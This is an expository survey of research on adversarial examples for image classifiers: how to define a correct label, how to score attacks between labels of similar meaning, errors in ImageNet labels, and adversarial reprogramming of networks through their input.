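The digit study treats people's answers as correct. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* needed a different standard because it tests whether perturbations made for neural networks can also mislead people. If adversarial examples were defined as images on which a classifier departs from human judgement, nobody could ever fool a person, since the person's answer would automatically be correct. The researchers therefore reject that definition. They point out that some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, have a correct answer whatever people say, and that people in a hurry would probably be bad at that task. They reject imperceptibility as a condition for a similar reason, since an image that changes a person's answer has changed what that person perceives.

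Photographs have no such independent answer, so the researchers followed the usual practice and gave each perturbed image the label that people had given the clean one.

The experiment had 38 participants. In each session they sorted images into two classes: dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbages. The researchers computed the perturbations on ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding to each network a layer that blurs the image as the human eye does away from the centre of gaze. Each perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, enough for people to notice on a screen. Each image appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns. Participants then pressed one of two buttons.

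They saw four kinds of image:

- **Clean:** an unperturbed photograph.
- **Attacked:** a photograph with a perturbation towards the other class in the pair.
- **Flipped:** the same photograph with the perturbation upside down.
- **False:** a photograph of something else, such as an airplane, with a slightly larger perturbation towards one of the two classes.

The flipped images test whether people make mistakes simply because the picture is noisier. A flipped perturbation adds as much noise as an unflipped one, but it hardly ever changed the labels assigned by two networks kept out of the ensemble. The unflipped perturbations fooled those networks between 57% and 89% of the time.

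The false images test whether the perturbation affects which mistake people make. Neither label is correct for an airplane, so a participant who cannot perceive the perturbation's direction should choose the attacker's label half the time. Participants chose it significantly more than half the time in all three pairs. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. It was significant among quick responses but not among the slowest third.

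Participants also made more mistakes on attacked images. The researchers show average accuracy in a chart without stating the values, but they do report how many participants did worse:

| Pair | Participants | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than on flipped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cats | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbages | 32 | 21 | 23 |

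Averaged over all trials, the difference between attacked and flipped images was significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). The perturbations influenced many participants, but this does not show that the typical effect was large.

The researchers also ask whether their perturbations fooled people or changed the true class. They conclude that the perturbations fooled people, because viewers with unlimited time generally still give the original label. This argument depends on having a more reliable group of people to consult. If an attack also changed the answers of viewers with unlimited time, researchers could not use human labels to tell whether those viewers were wrong or the image now belonged to another class. The researchers accept that work on such attacks would need a better source of correct labels.

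### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that this experiment does not prove that adversarial examples exist for people. They accept that perturbations of this size are more than arbitrary noise to human viewers. But they note that participants were right only about 75% of the time under normal conditions, where chance was 50%, that the paired classes were similar in meaning, and that the images extended well into peripheral vision.

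Attacks on neural networks face none of these limits. Wichmann and Geirhos made a standard ResNet-50 network label a photograph of bananas as "baseball", "power drill" or "African crocodile" by changing each pixel value by at most 1% of the brightness range. In their proposed equivalent for people, viewers would choose between "banana" and "crocodile" while looking directly at the image for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, and the L∞ bound would be 0.01. They believe that no perturbation can pass this test, because people recognise objects mainly by shape, which a tiny perturbation cannot change much. They call this claim the "crocodile conjecture" and describe the question as strictly unresolved.

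Their definition also excludes hard photographs, ambiguous pictures such as the rabbit-duck drawing, and visual illusions, because each works only for particular images, whereas an attack on a neural network can start from any photograph and aim at any label. By this standard, Goodfellow's apple in a mesh bag is a hard photograph rather than an adversarial example.

If the conjecture is true, researchers can safely give a perturbed image the original's label when the bound is 0.01, at least where human judgement is the standard. The conjecture does not conflict with the other two studies, because they allowed much larger changes, with bounds of about 0.125 for the time-limited viewers and 0.3 for the L∞ digits. "Small perturbation" can therefore describe changes that differ in size by a factor of 30, and evidence about one size does not apply to another.

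### Guessing the classifier's label

Even when people keep the original label, they may notice some resemblance to the label the network gives. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this by asking people to guess what a machine had called adversarial images. Many of the images were "fooling" images, patterns with no proper label that a network nevertheless classifies as familiar objects. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such patterns and chose between AlexNet's label for each one and a random label from the rest of the set. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time.

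Later experiments made the choice harder. The table gives the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance would predict, and the share of images on which people did so:

| Task | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between the network's label and a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Choose between the network's first and second choices | 91% | 71% |
| Guess the network's label from a list of 48 | 88% | 79% |
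| Answer "What is this?" from the same 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| Match a label to one of eight images that look like television static | 81% | 100% |
| Guess the network's label for an altered digit, excluding the original digit | 89% | 73% |

Random guessing among 48 options is right only about 2% of the time, so a result can be above chance and still be low. The network's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images, against roughly 10% by chance, which is more informative.

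The "What is this?" experiment is the most relevant to the correct label, because participants gave their own answer rather than predicting a machine's. But they had to choose one of 48 labels, just as a classifier has to choose from its label set. A person who called an orange-yellow blob a bagel was choosing the best available match, and might well have answered "none of these" if that had been an option. The agreement shows that the network responds to features that people can also pick out, but not that the pattern is a picture of a bagel.

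Wichmann and Geirhos argue that anticipating a network's mistake is very different from making it, and the altered digits make this distinction clearer. The images came from an attack that could change up to 14% of the pixels, and people who viewed them in the original research still read them as the original digits. Zhou and Firestone asked participants which digit they would choose if they could not give that answer, so the participants identified a second-best label.

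### Evidence for the output label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether perturbations contain information that another classifier can learn from. They trained an ordinary classifier, used it to perturb each training image towards a chosen label, and stored the perturbed image under that label. Most of the new dataset would look mislabelled to a person, since a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat".

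Next, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new classifier on the relabelled images alone and tested it on unperturbed photographs with their usual labels. It performed well above chance. The visible objects no longer matched the labels in the training set, so the classifier must have learned the useful information from the perturbations. They call such patterns "non-robust features". These features help to predict the labels of ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse them.

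This result supports an argument that the output label is not arbitrary. A perturbation may make a classifier output "cat" by adding patterns that occur more often in pictures of cats. This would also explain transfer, since classifiers that learn from similar data can rely on the same patterns. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* makes a similar suggestion and mentions cases where the added patterns become visible. A cat image perturbed so that it is still classified as "computer" after rotations and other transformations develops computer-like features, and a patch that makes classifiers output "toaster" looks somewhat like a toaster.

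But evidence for a label does not make the label correct. When preparing the pet photographs for the same paper, the researchers removed pictures with large lawns or fields, because almost all of them showed dogs. A lawn is therefore evidence for "dog" in that collection, and a classifier that uses it will often be right, but the correct label for a cat on a lawn is still "cat". Ilyas and colleagues also rely on this distinction when they score their new classifier against the usual labels of ordinary photographs. Their experiment explains why a classifier might output "cat" for a perturbed dog, but the output is still an error if the task is to name the animal in the picture.

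### Images that contain the chosen object

Evidence and correctness are harder to distinguish when the attacker adds visible content. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to place a second object, called a carrier, behind the main subject. If the subject is a cat and the attacker wants the label "ambulance", the carrier can be a related object such as a minivan, a hybrid that is still a minivan but has some features of an ambulance, or an actual ambulance. The attack then uses the gradient of a ResNet-50 classifier to adjust the whole image, to make that classifier output the chosen label.

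Jiang and colleagues paired 20 subjects with 30 chosen labels and built each image in three ways. The first, the composite method, pastes the subject onto a new background and then attacks the result. The second repaints the background around the subject before the attack, and the third repaints and attacks at the same time. Jiang and colleagues tested transfer on five other classifiers, counting a success if the chosen label was among a classifier's five most probable labels. This is a looser test than requiring the chosen label to be the classifier's output.

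| Method | Related carrier | Hybrid carrier | Carrier is the chosen object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 7.23% | 15.17% | 34.23% |
| Repaint, then attack | 3.00% | 3.07% | 52.13% |
| Repaint and attack together | 5.10% | 5.30% | 55.07% |

Without any carrier, the rate was 2.17%. With the composite method, it rose steadily as the carrier more closely resembled the chosen object. With the other two methods, it was almost the same for related and hybrid carriers. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the image generator often failing to paint the requested features.

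Some of the success in the last column would have occurred without an attack. Averaged over the three methods, the five classifiers had the chosen label among their top five for about 36% of the images that contained the chosen object before any adversarial guidance, and for about 47% after the attack. For related carriers, the figures were about 1% and 5%. When Jiang and colleagues excluded images where the chosen label was already present, the composite method's average transfer over related carriers and chosen objects fell from 20.73% to 16.71%, so the attack had an effect of its own.

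Three annotators also looked at each of the 5,400 attacked images and picked the label that best described the primary subject. Their options were the real subject, the attacker's label and two unrelated labels. The majority chose the real subject for 5,398 images. This is strong evidence that the carrier stayed in the background, but it does not show that the attacker's label was false. Someone who notices both a cat and an ambulance will answer "cat" when asked for the primary subject, without denying that the picture contains an ambulance.

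Whether "ambulance" is an error therefore depends on the task. If the task is to name the main subject, the label is wrong for all three carriers. If any object in the picture is an acceptable answer, the label is correct once the picture contains a recognisable ambulance, and it was already correct before the attack began. With a minivan, the label is still wrong, although "minivan" and "ambulance" are close in meaning. With the hybrid, the answer depends on whether people would call the vehicle an ambulance, which the annotators were not asked. ImageNet's single label per photograph does not distinguish between these tasks, and the picture with the tennis ball and the strawberry raises the same problem.

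A classifier's label can also be correct by luck. Jiang and colleagues painted the visible carrier white in the composite images and reran ResNet-50, and 597 of the 1,130 previously successful attacks failed. Where the carrier was the chosen object, 54.6% failed. In the other 45.4%, the classifier still output the carrier's label, such as "ambulance", after the carrier had been painted over. Those outputs are errors under either task. They also suggest that in many of the unpainted images, the visible object that made the classifier's answer correct was not necessary for producing it.

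The paper's theoretical explanation of transfer runs into the same question about correctness. Jiang and colleagues imagine an ideal classifier whose probabilities reflect what an image really shows. Let γ be its probability for the chosen label minus its probability for the strongest rival, and let κ be an upper limit on how far practical classifiers differ from it on average. They prove that the share of practical classifiers that output the chosen label is at least

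1 − 2κ/γ²,

or zero if that number is negative. With κ = 0.05, for example, a lead of 0.5 guarantees a share of at least 60%. More content related to the chosen label should increase γ and therefore raise the guarantee.

The bound holds only when γ is positive, which means that the ideal classifier ranks the chosen label first. By the theorem's standard, that label is then correct, and the practical classifiers that output it are not mistaken. If the ideal answer is still "cat", as the annotators' votes suggest, γ is negative and the theorem does not guarantee transfer.

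## Errors between labels of similar meaning

Most researchers count an attack as fully successful if it changes a classifier's label from one dog breed to another, just as they would if the new label were "ambulance". Several groups have argued that the count should depend on what the labels mean. Their proposals concern labels that differ from the recorded one but are true of the picture, such as "dog" for a basenji, and labels that are false but close to the truth, such as "whippet" for a basenji.

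### Semantic mismatch

Zhao and colleagues call the usual test "label mismatch" and propose replacing it with "semantic mismatch". The mug labelled "turnip" is adversarial under both tests, but the mug labelled "cup" is adversarial only under label mismatch.

They claim two benefits. The first is realism, since a measure that ignores how people judge the labels gives a poor idea of what attacks mean for security and privacy. The second is practical, since a researcher testing a commercial classifier may not know its label set. If "basenji" is not in the set, every basenji picture counts as a label mismatch even without an attack, but a person can still judge whether the returned labels relate to dogs.

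Zhao and colleagues treat an output as related if it belongs to the "broader semantic category" of the correct label. (Their conclusion reverses this rule, but their examples and their test follow it.) The rule could mean that only the name of the broader category counts as related, or that anything within the category does, including other breeds when the correct label is a breed. One of their examples supports the narrower reading. If someone wants to hide that a photograph shows the inside of their home, it does not help them if a classifier mistakes the bedroom for a living room, so Zhao and colleagues suggest a stricter test for that case. They would not need one if the ordinary rule already treated "living room" as related to "bedroom".

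The narrow rule only stops researchers from counting correct answers as errors, such as "dog" for a basenji, and it fits the error-region definition well. The loose rule also stops them from counting some false answers as errors.

### A test on Google Cloud Vision

Zhao and colleagues tried their approach on two services of Google Cloud Vision, one that detects objects and one that assigns labels to the whole image. They used 400 photographs with ImageNet labels and randomly chose another label for each as the attacker's goal. They computed perturbations of up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps on four ImageNet classifiers at once, with each of three loss functions. The Logit attack, which simply raises the chosen label's score, worked best.

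One judge compared the returned labels, at most ten per image, with the original and chosen labels. An untargeted attack succeeded if none of them was related to the original label, and a targeted attack succeeded if at least one was related to the chosen label.

| Service and type of success | Clean images | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, untargeted | 31.50% | 53.00% | 51.75% | 62.50% |
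| Object detection, targeted | 0% | 9.00% | 8.50% | 19.25% |
| Label detection, untargeted | 9.75% | 34.00% | 22.50% | 35.00% |
| Label detection, targeted | 0% | 4.50% | 2.25% | 6.25% |

Even without an attack, object detection returned nothing related to the original label for 31.5% of the photographs. Compared with the results on clean images, the Logit attack added 31 percentage points to the failure rate of object detection and about 25 to that of label detection.

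Zhao and colleagues found object detection much easier to mislead than label detection. Part of the difference may come from the number of labels each returned. Object detection averaged 2.6 labels per clean image and label detection almost ten, and a longer list is more likely to include something related.

After the attack, object detection reported people less often and animals more often, while label detection produced more labels such as "art", "painting" and "grass". Both services used fewer distinct labels than before, although the attacker had targeted 310 distinct labels and the photographs had only 266.

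The test relied on one person's judgement, and Zhao and colleagues recommend more annotators. They give the example of an attacked picture of an espresso, for which the service returned "tableware" and "dishware". Annotators might disagree about whether this attack succeeded, because the labels are wrong only if the important content is the coffee rather than the cup.

### Where attacked images end up

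The choice between the two tests matters because attacks on ImageNet often produce labels similar in meaning to the correct one. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* examines 289,244 attacked images that transferred from one classifier to another. They came from 19,025 photographs that seven classifiers had all labelled correctly. One of the two attacks had an L∞ bound of 38/255, more than twice the 16/255 in the Google test, and the other kept the L₂ distance small.

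In 71.1% of cases, the new label was among the attacked classifier's five most probable labels for the clean photograph. The correct label ranked first, so a label chosen at random from the 999 wrong ones would be one of the other four 0.4% of the time.

The new labels also tended to stay within the same branch of WordNet. A large branch would keep many of its images by chance, so the table compares the observed share with the share that random wrong labels would give:

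| Original label | Classes in the branch | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 12.9% | 84.6% |
| Bird | 59 | 5.8% | 71.4% |
| Reptile | 36 | 3.5% | 62.8% |
| Hoofed mammal | 17 | 1.6% | 44.3% |
| Feline | 13 | 1.2% | 51.3% |

The canine figure is the highest, but the feline figure is further above chance, at more than 40 times the expected share, so ImageNet's many dog breeds cannot explain the whole pattern. They do affect the totals, because each canine photograph produced about 21 transferred examples, compared with about 14 for each of the other photographs.

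The way the researchers made the images probably contributed to the result. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) describes the earlier experiment that the images came from. Each attack aimed at a random wrong label. After every step, the researchers checked whether any of the other six classifiers had changed its label, and they saved the image with the smallest perturbation that achieved this. Although the attacks did not seek out similar labels, saving the smallest successful perturbation favours whichever label lies just across the nearest boundary, which is often a similar one. An attack that continued to the full bound might have reached a less similar label.

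*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* concludes that many successful untargeted attacks result in "plausible misclassifications". It leaves open whether these misclassifications should still count as adversarial successes and how to measure the similarity of two classes.

### A similarity threshold

In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) proposed an alternative to the usual "fooling rate", which is the share of images whose label changes under attack. They count a change only if the similarity between the old and new labels is below a threshold T. As in the prediction-change definition, they compare two outputs of the same network, but they use only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

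For similarity they use the Wu–Palmer score, which depends on how far down the WordNet tree two labels a and b still share a category:

similarity(a, b) = 2 · depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b)),

where c is the most specific category that contains both. Suppose a small tree runs from object (depth 1) through animal (2), mammal (3) and dog (4) to basenji (5), and all other labels are also at depth 5. Someone attacks 20 basenji pictures with these results:

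| Output label | Shared category | Similarity | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basenji (no change) | – | 1.0 | 4 |
| Whippet | Dog | 0.8 | 8 |
| Tabby cat | Mammal | 0.6 | 4 |
| Goldfinch | Animal | 0.4 | 2 |
| Bucket | Object | 0.2 | 2 |

The label changed for 16 of the 20 images, so the fooling rate is 80%. With T = 0.7, the whippets no longer count and the success rate is 40%. It is 20% with T = 0.5 and 10% with T = 0.3, although the classifier's outputs are the same throughout.

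The effect is also large in real data. From the counts in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, one can calculate how many of the 289,244 successes would remain if researchers stopped counting changes within a given branch:

| Changes that no longer count | Successes that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Canine to canine | 84.4% |
| Mammal to mammal | 73.6% |
| Vertebrate to vertebrate | 61.0% |
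| Organism to organism | 54.1% |

Mopuri and colleagues set T at 0.7 because about 95% of ImageNet class pairs score lower. They suggest that users choose a value to suit their application, so success rates computed with different thresholds are not comparable.

The threshold also changes which attacks look strongest. Mopuri and colleagues ran seven attacks on four networks. DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary between two labels, had a high fooling rate but caused some of the least semantic damage. Universal perturbations, which apply the same pattern to every image, caused far more damage. They tend to push many different images towards a few dominant labels. On GoogLeNet, the outputs for 50,000 attacked images covered only 17% of the classes.

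A similarity rule lowers the success rate of untargeted attacks but raises that of targeted attacks, because an output close to the chosen label counts as a success. Zhao and colleagues count targeted successes this way, and Mopuri and colleagues would too.

### Labels that people accept

A tree of categories is only a substitute for asking people whether a label fits. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) showed each image and the network's label to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked whether the label was relevant. They counted the label as correct if at least four workers said yes.

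The judges' corrections reduced the error of a ResNet-101 network on clean photographs from 22.69% to 9.47%. On attacked photographs from 20 classes, the error was 92.04% by the recorded labels and 76.78% after the corrections.

The difference of about 15 points probably overstates how many labels the attack itself made acceptable. Stock and Cisse perturbed only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so the 92.04% appears to include the network's ordinary mistakes, many of which the judges had accepted on the clean photographs. In a separate, more direct count, the judges agreed with 22.01% of the network's labels for adversarial examples, though this figure does not match the corrected error rate.

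The network labeled one attacked picture "ambulance", while the recorded label is "jeep". The vehicle carries a red cross, so the new label may well be true. In other cases, agreement is weaker evidence that the label is true. When Stock and Cisse showed only the eight regions that mattered most to the network's decision, agreement rose to 30.80% and the corrected error fell to 70.68%, but some labels that seemed wrong for the whole picture looked plausible for the fragments. "Relevant" is also a loose standard, since "wing" is relevant to a picture of an airliner.

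### Overlapping ImageNet labels

Sometimes two ImageNet labels fit the same object equally well. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) identified 151 problematic classes in 48 groups. Some are near-synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". In other cases, one label names a kind of the other, as with "Indian elephant" and "tusker", or a part of it, as with "space bar" and "computer keyboard". WordNet defines "sunglasses" and "sunglass" differently, the latter as a lens for starting fires, but the pictures in both classes show sunglasses.

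Classifiers can hardly separate labels of similar meaning even without an attack. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, on the training pictures labelled "laptop". It output "notebook" for 44.6% of them and "laptop" for 35.8%. A tiny perturbation may change the output from one to the other, and a researcher who requires an exact label match would count this as a successful attack. Keeping only images that the classifier first labelled correctly does not prevent this, because the new label is as correct as the original.

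The recorded labels are often wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 images of the validation set, from which most attack studies draw their original images. About 12% had an incorrect label, 33.3% needed more than one, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes. In an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), roughly 40% of the images received several labels. These shares depend on the annotators' instructions. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, and later only those that stand out at first sight.

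One photograph's recorded label is "Saharan horned viper", but Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and corrected the label to "sidewinder", a similar-looking American snake. If an attack changed a classifier's answer from the recorded label to "sidewinder", the new answer would be correct, but exact matching would count the attack as a success.

Label errors also affect datasets built to be difficult. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 pictures that its makers presented as "natural adversarial examples". Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of them are mislabeled, assuming that two strong models behave on these pictures as they do on ImageNet.

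To measure ordinary accuracy, Volkov and colleagues accept any output in the set

L* = L ∪ {b : b is equivalent to some a in L},

where L contains all the labels that annotators gave the image. "Notebook" is then correct for a laptop. Researchers could score attacks in the same way, and the rule would remove many false successes without a similarity threshold. It would still count "whippet" as an error for a basenji, because no annotator should put both breeds on one dog. The rule has a cost of its own in pictures with several objects, where an attacker could move the label from the main subject to something in the background without being charged with an error.

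### Close in meaning, far apart in consequence

False labels that are close to the truth are harder to deal with. Excusing them raises three problems, which concern appearance, consequences and stability.

Similarity in meaning does not always match similarity in appearance. Mopuri and colleagues also measured visual similarity, by comparing the weights that a network's final layer uses for two classes. In one example, DeepFool made GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit. The two labels' Wu–Palmer score is only 0.46, so the change counts as a serious error at T = 0.7. But their visual similarity is 0.23, while 95% of class pairs score below 0.1, and both objects have a bumpy surface. Judged by appearance, this is one of the more understandable mistakes a network could make. The Wu–Palmer score does not reflect this resemblance because it depends only on the labels' positions in the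 WordNet tree.

Confusing labels of similar meaning can also have serious consequences. The death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom belong to the same genus, so they are close together in a biological tree, but someone who mistakes a death cap for a Caesar's mushroom and eats it may die. Confusing a mushroom with a bucket would be a much larger error in meaning but would probably harm nobody. Similarly, "stop" and "speed limit" are both traffic signs, but a car that confuses them may cause an accident.

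Two of the three people who proposed semantic mismatch later chose the opposite rule for this reason. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) studied attacks that write a misleading word on an image. They counted every misclassification as a success because any of them may be harmful in a critical application, such as when one road sign is recognised as another. The attacks worked better when the model represented the written word and the image as similar. This similarity need not match similarity of meaning, but the results suggest that a rule that excludes errors between close labels may exclude the errors that an attacker can cause most easily.

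A threshold can hide how unstable a classifier is. Mopuri and colleagues measured how far the original label fell in the network's ranking, giving larger falls higher scores. On ResNet-152, DeepFool scored 0.02 and projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps to raise the loss, scored 0.71. DeepFool never pushed the original label below third place. A researcher who tried only DeepFool and applied a threshold would conclude that the network rarely makes serious errors, when in fact the errors are mild because DeepFool stops at the first boundary it crosses.

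Even ordinary disturbances can change labels. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues applied random noise and contrast changes to their 19,025 photographs, within the same bound as the attacks, and at least one of the seven classifiers changed its label for 9,615 of them. If most of these changes were between similar classes, a similarity threshold would make the classifiers look much steadier than they are. Mopuri and colleagues accept that all label changes should count equally when measuring robustness, and they offer their measures as a supplement to the fooling rate.

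### Attacks and defences across a hierarchy

Researchers can test each level of the label tree separately instead of excusing close errors. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) introduced attacks that use the tree, along with a benchmark of species photographs for measuring how severe the resulting errors are. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) describes two attacks on classifiers that first choose a broad label, such as "vehicle", and then a specific one. One attack stops when the broad label changes, and the other stops when only the specific label changes. Reporting both results shows how easily an attacker can cause each kind of error, without requiring a threshold.

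In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that existing versions of CLIP trained to resist attacks on specific classes resisted attacks on broader classes poorly. CLIP compares an image with written class names, so a researcher can test it on a broader class by using "equine" in place of "horse" and "zebra". Perturbations computed against the broader classes also caused many errors among the specific ones, especially at larger bounds. This is further evidence against treating a classifier's errors as harmless just because they have so far stayed within a category.

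Dong and colleagues therefore train on all levels at once. Their attack maximises a weighted sum of the losses at every level. The weight for level l is 1 − l/(L + 1), where level 0 holds the specific classes and level L is the top of the tree. If L is 3, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They then train the model to resist these perturbations, and report better results than earlier methods on 15 datasets.

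Many measures of severity average over errors only, so they can get worse when a classifier improves. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) defines severity as the distance in the tree to the closest category that contains both labels, and averages it over the wrong answers. If a classifier makes nine errors at distance 1 and one at distance 6, the average is 1.5. Fixing the nine smaller errors improves the classifier but raises the average to 6. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) reports a real case, without any attack, in which a version of the model BioCLIP-2 named an organism's phylum correctly 98.5% of the time but had one of the worst severity scores at that level, because the few remaining errors were on difficult items. A score for attacks should therefore average over all attacked images, or appear next to the success rate.

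### Weighting errors by cost

The mushroom and road-sign cases show that distance in a tree is a poor guide to harm. One reply is to weight each error by its cost. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) gives the simplest version, for a classifier with two labels:

cost = c_FP · FP + c_FN · FN,

where FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives, and each c is the cost of one such error. Suppose a mushroom classifier looks for poisonous species. Throwing away an edible mushroom costs 1 and eating a poisonous one costs 1,000. Under attack, classifier A wrongly rejects 40 edible mushrooms and accepts 1 poisonous one, for a total cost of 1,040. Classifier B rejects only 10 but accepts 3, for a total of 3,010. B makes 13 errors and A makes 41, but A is much safer.

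With more labels, the two costs become a table with an entry for every pair of original and output labels. The other scoring rules are special cases of this table. Label mismatch assigns a cost of 1 to every change, and a similarity threshold assigns 0 to changes between close labels and 1 to the rest. Using a threshold therefore assumes that errors between close labels have no cost, which is often wrong. For example, it would assign a cost of 0 to confusing the deadly death cap with the edible Caesar's mushroom.

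Developers can also take the seriousness of different errors into account when they train a defence. In randomised smoothing, a developer classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label, which makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change that label. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes variants that multiply the training loss for sensitive examples, where errors are more serious, by a factor λ of at least 1. With λ = 1, training is the same as usual. A higher value gives priority to the sensitive examples, possibly with worse results on the others.

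Weighting errors by severity requires someone to decide how serious each error is. ImageNet has 999,000 ordered pairs of different labels and isn't tied to any application, so nobody can say how serious it is to call a basenji a whippet. The answer would differ between a photo album and a dog show. An attacker can also choose the most serious error within reach, which may be far worse than the average error a standard attack produces. A severity-weighted test should therefore look for the most serious error an attacker can cause from each image. Severity is separate from whether a label is false, since "whippet" is false for a basenji even where the mistake does no harm.

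## How a classifier is reprogrammed through its input

In reprogramming, an attacker tries to make a classifier perform a different task from the one it learned by changing only its input, not its weights. In an ordinary attack, the aim is to make the classifier fail at its original task. Elsayed and colleagues introduced reprogramming in 2018, when they made ImageNet classifiers count squares, read handwritten digits and sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

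One motive for reprogramming a classifier is to get free computation. A spammer could use an online photo service's image classifier to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated accounts. The service would do nearly all the computation, because the spammer only has to add a stored pattern to each puzzle and look up the answer in a list.

### Three functions

Let f be the fixed classifier, x an input of the new task and g(x) its correct answer in that task. Reprogramming takes three steps:

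1. An input function h_f places x in the middle of a learned frame, the program, to make an image of the size that f accepts.
2. The classifier f labels this image as it would any other.
3. An output function h_g, the label mapping, translates the label into an answer to the new task.

The attacker wants h_g(f(h_f(x))) = g(x) for as many inputs as possible. In the 2018 experiments, h_g is a list fixed in advance, so the attacker only has to learn the program.

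The attacker places the same program around every input, whereas an ordinary targeted attack needs a separate perturbation for each image. The attacker needs the correct answers only while training the program. After that, they can submit a digit without knowing which digit it is and read the answer from the output.

### Training the program

Elsayed and colleagues define the program P and the combined image X_adv as

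P = tanh(W ⊙ M),  X_adv = X̃ + P.

Here X̃ is the small image x padded to full size, and W contains one adjustable number for every pixel value of the full-size image. The mask M is 0 in the middle and 1 in the frame, and ⊙ multiplies W and M position by position, so the program is zero wherever x goes. The tanh function keeps each value between −1 and 1, the range these networks use for pixels. No smaller bound applies, so the frame can have any colours. The mask is optional and served only to make the images in the experiments easier to interpret.

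Training minimises the loss

−log p(ℓ(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²,

where y is the correct answer in the new task, ℓ(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for it, and p is the probability that the classifier gives to that label. (The paper writes h_g for this translation from answers to labels as well as for the reverse.) If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.2, the first term is about 1.6, and at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The second term discourages large values in W, to reduce overfitting.

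At each step, the attacker puts the current program around a batch of training images, runs the classifier, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and adjusts W to lower the loss. This is close to a targeted attack, except that a single perturbation has to work for the whole dataset, with a different chosen label for each class.

Computing this gradient requires access to the classifier's weights. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) notes that reprogramming a closed model often relies on zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs on slightly different inputs. The paper also distinguishes two common kinds of program for images, a frame around the picture and a pattern laid over it.

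### Counting squares

For the counting task, Elsayed and colleagues drew images of 36 by 36 pixels with one to ten white squares, each in one of 16 positions. They placed these in the middle of an image of 299 by 299 pixels, which left 264,315 values for the program. The first ten ImageNet labels stood for the numbers:

| Squares | Label | Squares | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tench | 6 | Electric ray |
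| 2 | Goldfish | 7 | Stingray |
| 3 | White shark | 8 | Cock |
| 4 | Tiger shark | 9 | Hen |
| 5 | Hammerhead | 10 | Ostrich |

In this task, the label "white shark" stands for three, so if the classifier outputs "tiger shark" for a picture of three squares, the count is wrong even though the two fish are similar. The order of the list is unrelated to the meaning of the labels, so "ostrich" stands for ten even though ostriches have no connection to that number.

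Inception V3, one of six ImageNet networks in the study, correctly counted the squares in 99.9% of 100,000 test images. This figure alone does not prove that the network had learned to count, because practically every test image had already appeared in training. One to ten squares can be arranged in 16 positions in only 58,650 ways, and training used about 20 million randomly drawn images.

### Digits, photographs and random weights

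The MNIST results are better evidence, because the test digits were new. Inception V3 labelled 97.5% of them correctly, almost the same as the 97.8% on the training digits, so the program had not simply memorised its examples. The table gives the accuracy of all six networks, in per cent:

| Network | Counting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, shuffled pixels | MNIST, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
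| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 69.11 | 97.09 | 45.39 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 66.83 | 97.15 | 18.61 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 67.19 | 96.83 | 11.35 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 62.10 | 96.91 | 10.32 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 63.01 | 96.78 | 17.56 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 58.58 | 97.17 | 93.25 |

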